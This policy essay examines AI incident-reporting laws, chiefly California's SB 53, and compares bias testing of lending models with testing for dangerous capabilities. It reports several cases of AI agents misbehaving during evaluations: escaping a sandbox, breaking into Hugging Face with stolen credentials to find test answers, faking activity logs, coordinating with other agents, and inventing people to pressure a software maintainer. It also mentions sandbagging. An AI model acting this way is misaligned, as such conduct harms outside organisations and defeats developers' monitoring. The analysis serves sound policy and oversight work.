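| AI Incident Database | Anyone | No | None | The public |
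| EU, high-risk systems | The supplier | Yes, but a breach of rights is enough | 2 to 15 days | A national authority |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer | Usually | 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | The developer, and the public if they wish | Yes, except for some deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES, or another authority if danger is imminent |
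| RAISE Act | Large developers | Depends on the kind of incident | 72 hours | A new state office |

### How California's reports came to an emergency agency

SB 53 originally covered more incidents and sent reports to a different office. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report to the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Reportable incidents included any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, a loss of control even if it damaged only money or property, and any deception of the developer outside a suitable test.

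By September, legislators had moved the reports to Cal OES and narrowed the definitions of incidents. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". But legislators broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

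Cal OES is an all-hazards agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. California therefore has a joint institution of a kind, but it handles frontier AI alongside cyberattacks and natural disasters, and people who think a hiring tool discriminated against them have to report it elsewhere.

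An emergency agency like Cal OES can pass on an urgent warning at night and already has contacts at power companies and hospitals, while an attorney general's office has the skills to get documents from a reluctant company. The law divides these strengths by sending developers' incident reports to Cal OES and whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General. If a developer decides that an event isn't reportable, Cal OES depends on someone else to report it.

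### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the sandbox's only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and exploited it to gain wider access. They then moved through OpenAI's research computers until they found one connected to the internet.

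They then reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent seemed to be responsible, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

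According to a summary by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the independent evaluator METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI let the investigators examine 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

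At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to rule out because it requires no injury, and an agent that fakes its activity logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

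The statute's wording excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents were told to hack a target inside the sandbox, but they attacked the sandbox itself and then another company.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not explain. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, so a lawyer could argue that the break-in met the requirement. Another could reply that agents looking for test answers came nowhere near killing 50 people. Snow spoke before METR's late-August report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His conclusion is defensible, but the case was closer than most coverage suggested.

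The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the break-in. Its deception clause had no such requirement, and the draft counted a loss of control that damaged property. The break-in therefore did not have to be reported because legislators had narrowed the bill.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 covered none of these events. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had analysed the bill, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

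### A broader system or a lower threshold

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but its wording supports him because an event could be reportable without causing an injury.

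In September he and other legislators called on AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, links the call to the break-in. The legislators' statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), proposes no change to the reporting rules.

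OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

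This wording is too narrow because it fits the Hugging Face case almost exactly. In July, the day before OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the barrier meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That model apparently didn't break into anyone's systems, so OpenAI's definition would not cover the incident. The request's emphasis is also slightly misplaced, because SB 53's reporting form already asks whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The break-in went unreported mainly because it had not injured anyone.

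The request for monitoring is more useful. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive who suspects that costly new rules would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That may be part of the motive, but it's a better reason to exempt small companies than to leave large ones unmonitored.

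California's November 2026 recommendations go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces plans to expand safety incident reporting, together with independent testing throughout development and powers to shut a model down. It mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. It does not propose a new threshold, so legislators will have to choose one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

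The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published its own advice eight days earlier. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and they say that how this information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. If the law is meant to produce evidence, its threshold was set badly, because it excluded the most informative AI incident of the year.

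None of these proposals would add bias complaints to Cal OES's portal, and adding them probably would not have helped. An office that received every complaint about hiring tools, chatbots and fraud would still have heard nothing from OpenAI in May. A duty to report whenever a model gets past a containment control, even if no one is injured, would have applied as soon as OpenAI discovered the escape.

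A system that took security reports from victims as well as developers might have helped. If Hugging Face had reported its intrusion to an office that also held OpenAI's notes on irregular agents, an analyst could perhaps have matched the two before OpenAI did. Such a system would still cover only a narrow range of harms.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a stronger case for such breadth. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer can't see what it does. A law that collects reports only from developers of the largest models would miss such a worm. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone involved in putting a model to use, and criteria based on a system's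 autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used to train it.

They also note that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that RAISE gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to submit. A common form would help with this, whatever kind of harm was being reported.

So the break-in is a reason to lower the threshold, and the worm is a reason to accept reports from more people about more models. Neither is much of a reason to put reports of discrimination and escaped agents in the same queue. The better reason is that a change to a general-purpose model can make it worse in many ways at once. The first signs might be scattered complaints about biased rankings and bad medical advice, and only someone who saw all of them would notice the pattern.

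### Security and confidentiality

Alejandro Ortega proposes a separate reporting channel in *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (2025). He models it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a national security case, a documented argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. After an incident, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would keep the details confidential and help correct the developer's procedures.

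A written security case would make it easier to decide what to report. If a developer has argued that its agents are safe because they cannot reach the internet, any incident in which an agent reaches it would disprove that argument and be reportable, even if no one was hurt. Officials would not need to estimate how close the agent came to killing 50 people. However, Ortega designed the regime for systems already in use, so a government would have to extend it to internal testing to cover a case like Hugging Face.

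Nothing comparable exists for hiring tools, and a 24-hour deadline would make little sense for them, because discrimination usually shows up only in the records of hundreds of applicants, months after the first of them was denied an interview.

Confidentiality is the strongest reason for keeping the channels apart. A report on an escape may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, and engineers will write more frankly if competitors and journalists can't read it. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. If a joint system applied the same exemption to bias complaints, a rejected applicant could not find out that 40 others had complained about the same tool. If it instead made escape reports as public as bias complaints should be, developers would disclose as little as the law allowed.

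A joint system could have two sets of rules, but staff would have to decide which applied to each report before they understood it. That is a nuisance with complaints about faulty chatbots and could be serious if someone has filed a report in the wrong place.

Secrecy has drawbacks for frontier incidents too. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that outside researchers may learn very little from a report vague enough to protect their identities. The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED points out that California requires companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent rule for escaped models.

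American aviation deals with part of this problem by separating incident reporting from enforcement. Pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. An AI version could publish an account of each escape once the flaw was fixed. But AI developers would be harder to anonymize than pilots because there are only a handful of them, and a developer can hardly describe its newest model without identifying itself.

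A middle option is also possible. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a "federated and comprehensive" framework that gathers data across sectors, with compulsory reports to an independent body. In a federated system, agencies could keep their own reporting channels but use a common format. An employment regulator and Cal OES could then compare reports about the same model without opening all their files to each other.

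International reporting will need a common format in any case, because countries that cannot agree on what a serious incident is will find it hard to warn each other about one. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond one country's authorities. They propose criteria that countries could use as a common reference point, with each country still responding under its own laws.

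### Sorting twenty thousand reports

The most common practical objection to a joint system is that analysts would receive more complaints than they could handle. That depends on how well they can sort the complaints. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A joint office receives 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 are precursors to a possible catastrophe. Its staff use a screen, perhaps a checklist or an AI model, that catches 90% of precursors and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It passes

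0.90 × 20 = 18 precursors

0.02 × 19,980 ≈ 400 other reports

Analysts then spend five days investigating each of these 418 reports. At 220 working days a year, this takes nine or ten analysts. About 96% of the reports they investigate will not be precursors.

A narrow office receives only 200 reports, all from developers, and 8 of them are precursors. It investigates every one.

| | Joint office | Narrow office |
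|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20,000 | 200 |
| Reports investigated | 418 | 200 |
| Precursors found | 18 | 8 |
| Analysts needed | 9 or 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Days of investigation per precursor | 116 | 125 |

On these numbers, the joint office finds more than twice as many precursors for slightly less work on each, so the objection about drowning fails. But the result depends heavily on the 2% false alarm rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary reports, the office would need 23 analysts and spend about 280 days per precursor. At a rate of roughly 2.2%, the two offices would spend the same time per precursor, so the joint office has almost no margin.

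The example also leaves out the cost of screening. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 20,000 reports, the joint office would need about two more full-time staff and would cost slightly more per precursor than the narrow one.

AI could reduce this cost. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well language models classify incidents, using a small pilot sample. Several models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other when sorting incidents by severity, type of risk and cause. They did much worse at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human standard on all five classifications after the researchers refined its instructions.

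However, a model that sorts reports by severity could miss precursors to a catastrophe. If an agent escaped but did no harm, the model could correctly rate the incident as harmless and rank it last. Reports from the public would also be harder to screen than reports from developers, because an applicant or a chatbot user cannot attach the system logs that would reveal a failed safeguard. A 2% false alarm rate is therefore optimistic for a system that takes both kinds of report, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

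A government could avoid much of the problem by keeping both offices and having the complaints office refer cases. Its staff would refer only reports that involve an agent or a general-purpose model and mention a specific sign, such as a hidden error, a defeated safeguard or access that the system should not have had. Suppose this leaves 2,000 reports containing 15 of the 20 precursors, and that the screen wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary reports because these cases are harder to sort. The screen would then pass 13 or 14 precursors and about 200 other reports. Five analysts could investigate them all, spending about 80 analyst-days for each precursor found.

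The narrow office would still need its own reports from developers, since the referrals would include few events that happened inside a company and harmed nobody. The complaints office would have to find out which general-purpose model, if any, a hiring tool uses. The applicant can't tell the office, and the employer may not know, so the office would need the power to ask the vendor.

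## Testing models for bias and for dangerous capabilities

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, but evaluators can test a model for failures before people rely on it. A government could ask one laboratory to test for both everyday and catastrophic harms. The same staff would check whether a bank's lending model treats two groups of applicants unequally, and whether a general-purpose model would help someone make a biological weapon or could break into a network by itself.

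### The two tests step by step

To test the lending model, an evaluator chooses the groups to compare, such as applicants over and under 50, and the outcome, such as approval. She obtains the bank's past applications or invents some, runs them through the model, and compares the approval rates. If she finds a gap, she checks whether a factor lenders may legally consider, such as existing debt, explains it.

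To test whether a general-purpose model can help with biological weapons, an evaluator asks biologists which parts of the work would defeat an untrained person and writes questions about those parts. She first puts the questions to a version without the usual filters, to find out what the model knows, and then tries to get past the filters on the version the public will use. Biologists grade the answers and judge whether they offer more than a search engine does. To test for hacking ability, she puts an AI agent into a cyber range, a simulated network where it has to find a protected piece of data, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains.

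| Step | Bias in lending | Weapons or hacking | Shared or distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Decisions and applicants' records | The model with and without filters, often before release | Distinct |
| Test software | A program that submits cases and logs the results | The same kind of program | Shared, if both are language models |
| Test design | Compare groups on the same task | Find the most the model can do | Distinct |
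| Expertise | Lending and discrimination law | Biology or computer security | Distinct |
| Secrecy | Publish the method and results | Withhold dangerous answers and successful attacks | Mostly distinct |
| Containment | Protect applicants' personal data | Keep the agent away from real targets | Distinct |
| Statistics | Measure a gap between common outcomes | Find a rare outcome or rule it out | Shared theory, distinct methods |

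Software is the easiest part of testing to share. AISI made its testing software, Inspect, freely available in 2024. AISI's *Blog* also describes newer tools that help evaluators read an agent's logs and that stop a test once its estimates are precise enough. All of these would work for testing a chatbot that screens job applications for bias, but testing a lending model that turns twenty numbers into a score requires only a statistics package.

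Access for the two kinds of testing differs because different people control it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes how ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Using scores and criminal records, they found that it rated Black people as more likely to reoffend even after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. The analysis adds that outputs alone are often not enough. A college admissions algorithm, for example, may weigh essays, grades and activities in ways that outsiders cannot separate. A regulator can overcome this by demanding the records. For frontier models, the British and American institutes depend on developers to switch off the filters voluntarily, and a legal power over banks would not help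 them.

Evaluators testing for bias and those testing for dangerous capabilities both keep some questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. Publishing the results raises the same conflict as publishing incident reports. A rejected borrower needs to see the results of a bias test, but an attacker could use a correct answer about a pathogen from a capability test.

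### Common outcomes and rare ones

Suppose the lending model approves 60% of one group and 55% of another. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. In each group she needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

applicants. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much approvals vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applicants, or 6,100 per group.

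She can often manage with fewer by submitting each application twice and changing only the applicant's age. If the model approves only the younger version in 7% of pairs and only the older version in 2%, the gap is again five points, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect it. However, the model may infer age from something she left unchanged, such as the year the applicant finished school.

Now suppose the evaluator wants to show that a general-purpose model gives dangerous help less than once in 100,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence once this probability falls to 5%, which happens at about

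n = 3 ÷ p = 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. All 300,000 trials have to be clean. If one fails, she needs about 474,000 in total to support the same claim.

This is roughly a hundred times the 3,060 applicants in the lending test, and it may still not be enough. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means a hundred failures a day. The larger problem is that the trials resemble ordinary use, and someone who wants a weapon won't use the model that way. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 normal conversations might occur every time for a person who has found the right wording.

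### Searching for the worst case

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore look for the wording, tools and settings that produce the worst result, and seldom sample typical conversations. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. It made about 82,000 attempts per model, far fewer than the rule of three would require, yet every model failed. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3%. This rate depends on how skilled the attackers were, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how often ordinary users would receive dangerous help.

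*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. When a model fails a task, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a more skilled evaluator might have gotten it to succeed. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a low limit on computing power can hide an ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

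Bias testers can search for specific failures, as testers of dangerous capabilities do. A lending model that approves men and women at equal rates might still reject most women over 55 who have recently returned to work, and the overall rates would not show it. In 2020, Twitter users searched this way and noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, a pattern the company then confirmed.

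Repeating a test to confirm its result matters more for bias than for weapons capabilities. One refused loan doesn't show whether a bank discriminated, so an evaluator has to compare groups of applicants. If she checks 20 independent subgroups at the 5% significance level, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "gap" even when the model treats everyone alike, so she has to repeat the comparison on new applications. In weapons testing, a single correct set of instructions for a weapon is enough to count as a failure.

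### The UK institute's test incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. Evaluators had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, agents had temporarily stopped working on the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

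AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It did this because a human attacker would have that access, and it switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Mistakes in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route. But AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. It acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

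The staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. They found it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access. It is also adding live monitoring that can block an agent, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Cutting a cyber range off from outside connections makes it safer but less like a real attacker's environment.

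The incident also meant that the runs were no longer independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The rule of three requires independent runs, so an evaluator who counted these as 122 separate trials would have overstated her certainty.

Anthropic also had four incidents, which it traced to tests built by one partner. In those tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. AISI has since studied this behavior in simulations and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

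A test of a lending model cannot go wrong like this, because the model only produces an approval or a refusal, and nobody acts on it during the test. The evaluator has to keep applicants' records private, which any bank already knows how to do. Bias testers would need more protection only if the product were an agent, such as a recruiting assistant that writes to candidates. A joint laboratory would therefore save little on containment, because half its staff would not need the expensive facility it built.

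### Narrower remits in London and Washington

When the UK institute launched in November 2023, its stated aim was to explore all the risks, starting from social harms, according to eWeek. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

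Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He said that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He added that his department was already addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination.

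Ministers denied that this was a change of direction. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Kyle's statement that these had always been the team's priorities, and Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying the same. That was largely true of the institute's work, but less so of its brief. In 2024 AISI listed its test areas as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and impacts on society, and only the last of these left much room for testing bias.

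Critics saw this as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, criticised the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier models used in defence carry serious risks of their own. The critics also have a practical point, because funding remedies for bias is not the same as checking each new general-purpose model for it, and Kyle named nobody who would do the checking.

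The line he drew leaves the institute with some everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. It kept fraud and child sexual abuse material, and gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its publications since then cover fraud, flattery by chatbots, persuasion and whether chatbots misinform voters, as well as pathogens and hacking. No post on its blog since the change is about discrimination. AISI is still a joint institution, but it mostly takes on harms that involve an attacker or a misbehaving model. This grouping makes sense for testing, because an evaluator who can get a model to help with a cyberattack can use similar techniques to test whether it will write a scam.

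In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the official purpose as paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. CAISI has since changed its name again because the federal government now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's remit as demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with assessments of foreign systems, but does not list bias.

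The two institutes have fared very differently since. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days. In June, according to Transformer, it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two senior officials about reports of the order. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the halt was either partial or brief.

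Both institutes stopped working on bias, so the narrower remit cannot by itself explain why AISI found more vulnerabilities. Money and political support probably matter more. The auditor David Walker made a similar point to Congress about FEMA's place in its department. No one has shown that AISI would have found fewer vulnerabilities if ten of its staff had kept studying discrimination.

### Broader designs

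The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also has an older and broader programme. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists both safety and the management of harmful bias among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The framework's steps are to assign responsibility, identify risks, measure them and act on them. These steps suit any harm, but the framework does not supply the tests. NIST (2026) presents CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI research and testing, as separate programmes, so the agency has kept the general work but put it in a different office from the weapons tests.

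The governments' testing institutes also work together, in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They used one method for both everyday and more serious harms, though they did not test for discrimination.

California went furthest with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", so an organisation could qualify to assess bias, weapons or both. The law doesn't require any company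 to hire one of these organisations.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. The audits cover whatever harms other state laws cover, so one could examine discrimination and another a frontier developer's safety plan. Like SB 813, the law governs who may do an audit but doesn't require anyone to have one.

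Both kinds of testing need independent auditors, and these laws protect that independence. An auditor who is negotiating for a job with the company she audits is untrustworthy whether the audit concerns rejected borrowers or pathogens, and AB 1405 forbids such negotiations. SB 813 lets verification organisations charge market rates, as long as their payment doesn't depend on the result. It also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. The organisations must report each year on their methods, and may remove details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

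The Assembly committee lists earlier bills that tried to require audits, covering frontier models, automated decisions, bias in health care and companion chatbots. As of July 2026, California had not enacted the audit requirement in any of them. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no common standards. They have an interest in avoiding audits, but the objection was fair, and the two laws are a reasonable response to it.

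Lawmakers who require audits will have to specify which harms the audits cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory outside tests of the largest models for four catastrophic risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Illinois's frontier law, which requires yearly audits of the largest developers, also concerns catastrophic risk. In November, the Governor of California recommended independent testing and also recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which could cover bias.

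### Whether test builders or subject experts are scarcer

The case for a joint laboratory is strongest if the scarcest experts are those who can test models of any kind. They write tasks that measure what they are supposed to, get the best performance out of a model, and notice when an agent has cheated. Two separate laboratories would compete for these people, and both would be weaker.

IFP, a Washington think tank, provides some support for this. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do what the government has asked of it, but has about $15 million, and that it must pay senior researchers more than the top of the ordinary federal scale to compete with industry. IFP budgets only about a tenth as much for specialised outside expertise as for staff and overheads. That understates the cost of subject experts, because IFP expects the departments of energy and homeland security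 to help build the weapons tests with their existing staff. IFP also notes that industry is good at testing general capabilities, so this skill is scarce mainly within government.

The California Chamber of Commerce made the opposite case against an early draft of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for every use of AI. It argued that no seven people could know enough about all of health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law relies on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

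Governments have a kind of expertise in weapons that nobody else can supply. AISI argues that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests. According to Kyle, AISI's scientists work closely with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess models' abilities in sciences with both civilian and military uses, and the institute also draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

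Both skills are necessary, and they prevent different errors. Without a biologist, an evaluator might record a fluent but useless answer as dangerous, or miss one that would work. A biologist working alone might ask each question once, get a refusal, and conclude that the model is safe. Faulty instructions, open internet access and no live monitoring contributed to AISI's incident, and general evaluation skill should prevent mistakes of this kind.

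So governments seem shorter of test builders than of subject experts, though they need both. Test builders can work on more kinds of test than most subject experts can, which favours having one team of them that works with biologists on one project and employment lawyers on the next. The team could also train both groups, and training was the preparation that carried over best among Israel's hospitals. Bias testers would gain more than weapons testers, because discrimination regulators have lawyers and statisticians but probably few people who can test a general-purpose model. But bias testers would gain nothing if urgent frontier work took all of the team's time.

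## One regulator for bias complaints and frontier AI

A regulator can easily lend its test builders from one project to another, but merging whole agencies is a bigger step. The fourth premise of the shared-capacity argument is that a joint institution costs less than separate ones or gets more practice, and that it keeps its capacity for rare events. Saving money can reduce that capacity, because the easiest way for a merged agency to save is to reassign its rare-event specialists to other work.

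### What a merger saves

Economists identify an economy of scope by comparing costs. Let C(b, f) be the yearly cost of handling b bias complaints and supervising f frontier developers. There is an economy of scope if

C(b, f) < C(b, 0) + C(0, f)

The left side is the cost of one agency that does both jobs, and the right side is the combined cost of two agencies that do one each. The amount of each kind of work has to be the same on both sides, because an agency that spends less by doing less has not achieved an economy of scope.

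A regulator can use some capacities repeatedly without depleting them. Once a legislature has defined "AI system" or given officials the power to demand documents, every later case can rely on the same definition or power. Complaint forms and secure websites are nearly as reusable. For example, states could exchange confidential reports on frontier models through a platform that financial regulators already have (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

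Staff hours are different. An hour that an investigator spends on a hiring tool is an hour she cannot spend on an escaped agent.

Two agencies don't need to merge to share most of the capacities that aren't depleted by use. They can use the same form, and a legislature can give them the same powers. A merger therefore has to be justified by savings on support staff and managers, or by the freedom to move specialists between jobs.

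Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bias agency and a frontier agency each have 20 support staff and 40 specialists. If one set of support staff can serve both groups of specialists, which is optimistic, a merged agency needs 100 people instead of 120. Suppose bias complaints then rise, and managers move 20 frontier specialists to handle them.

| | Two agencies | Merged agency | Merged agency after complaints rise |
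|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Complaint specialists | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Frontier specialists | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 100 |

The agency still costs a sixth less than two separate ones and closes more complaints than before. But it has lost half its capacity for rare events, and no one could tell this from its accounts. If it hired 20 people to replace the specialists it had moved, it would need 120 staff, as many as the two separate agencies combined.

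The merged agency could also move staff the other way, assigning complaint investigators to the case if an AI agent escaped. Even if only ten of them were useful, it would have 50 people available, compared with 40 at a separate frontier agency. Fire brigades rely on this kind of reserve. It would help less with AI because the two kinds of investigation need different skills, but complaint investigators could still answer telephones and track down affected users.

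### Measured and unmeasured work

Managers could in principle move staff in either direction. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why they might keep moving them in the same one. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and so pays a wage that rises with those measures. With two tasks, the wage is

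w = a + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂

where *a* is a fixed salary, *x₁* and *x₂* are the measured results of the two tasks, and *m₁* and *m₂* are the rewards for each unit of result. If both tasks are equally tiring, the employee puts any extra hour into whichever task brings the larger reward. When nobody can measure the second task, *m₂* is in effect zero, so any reward for the first task draws effort away from the second.

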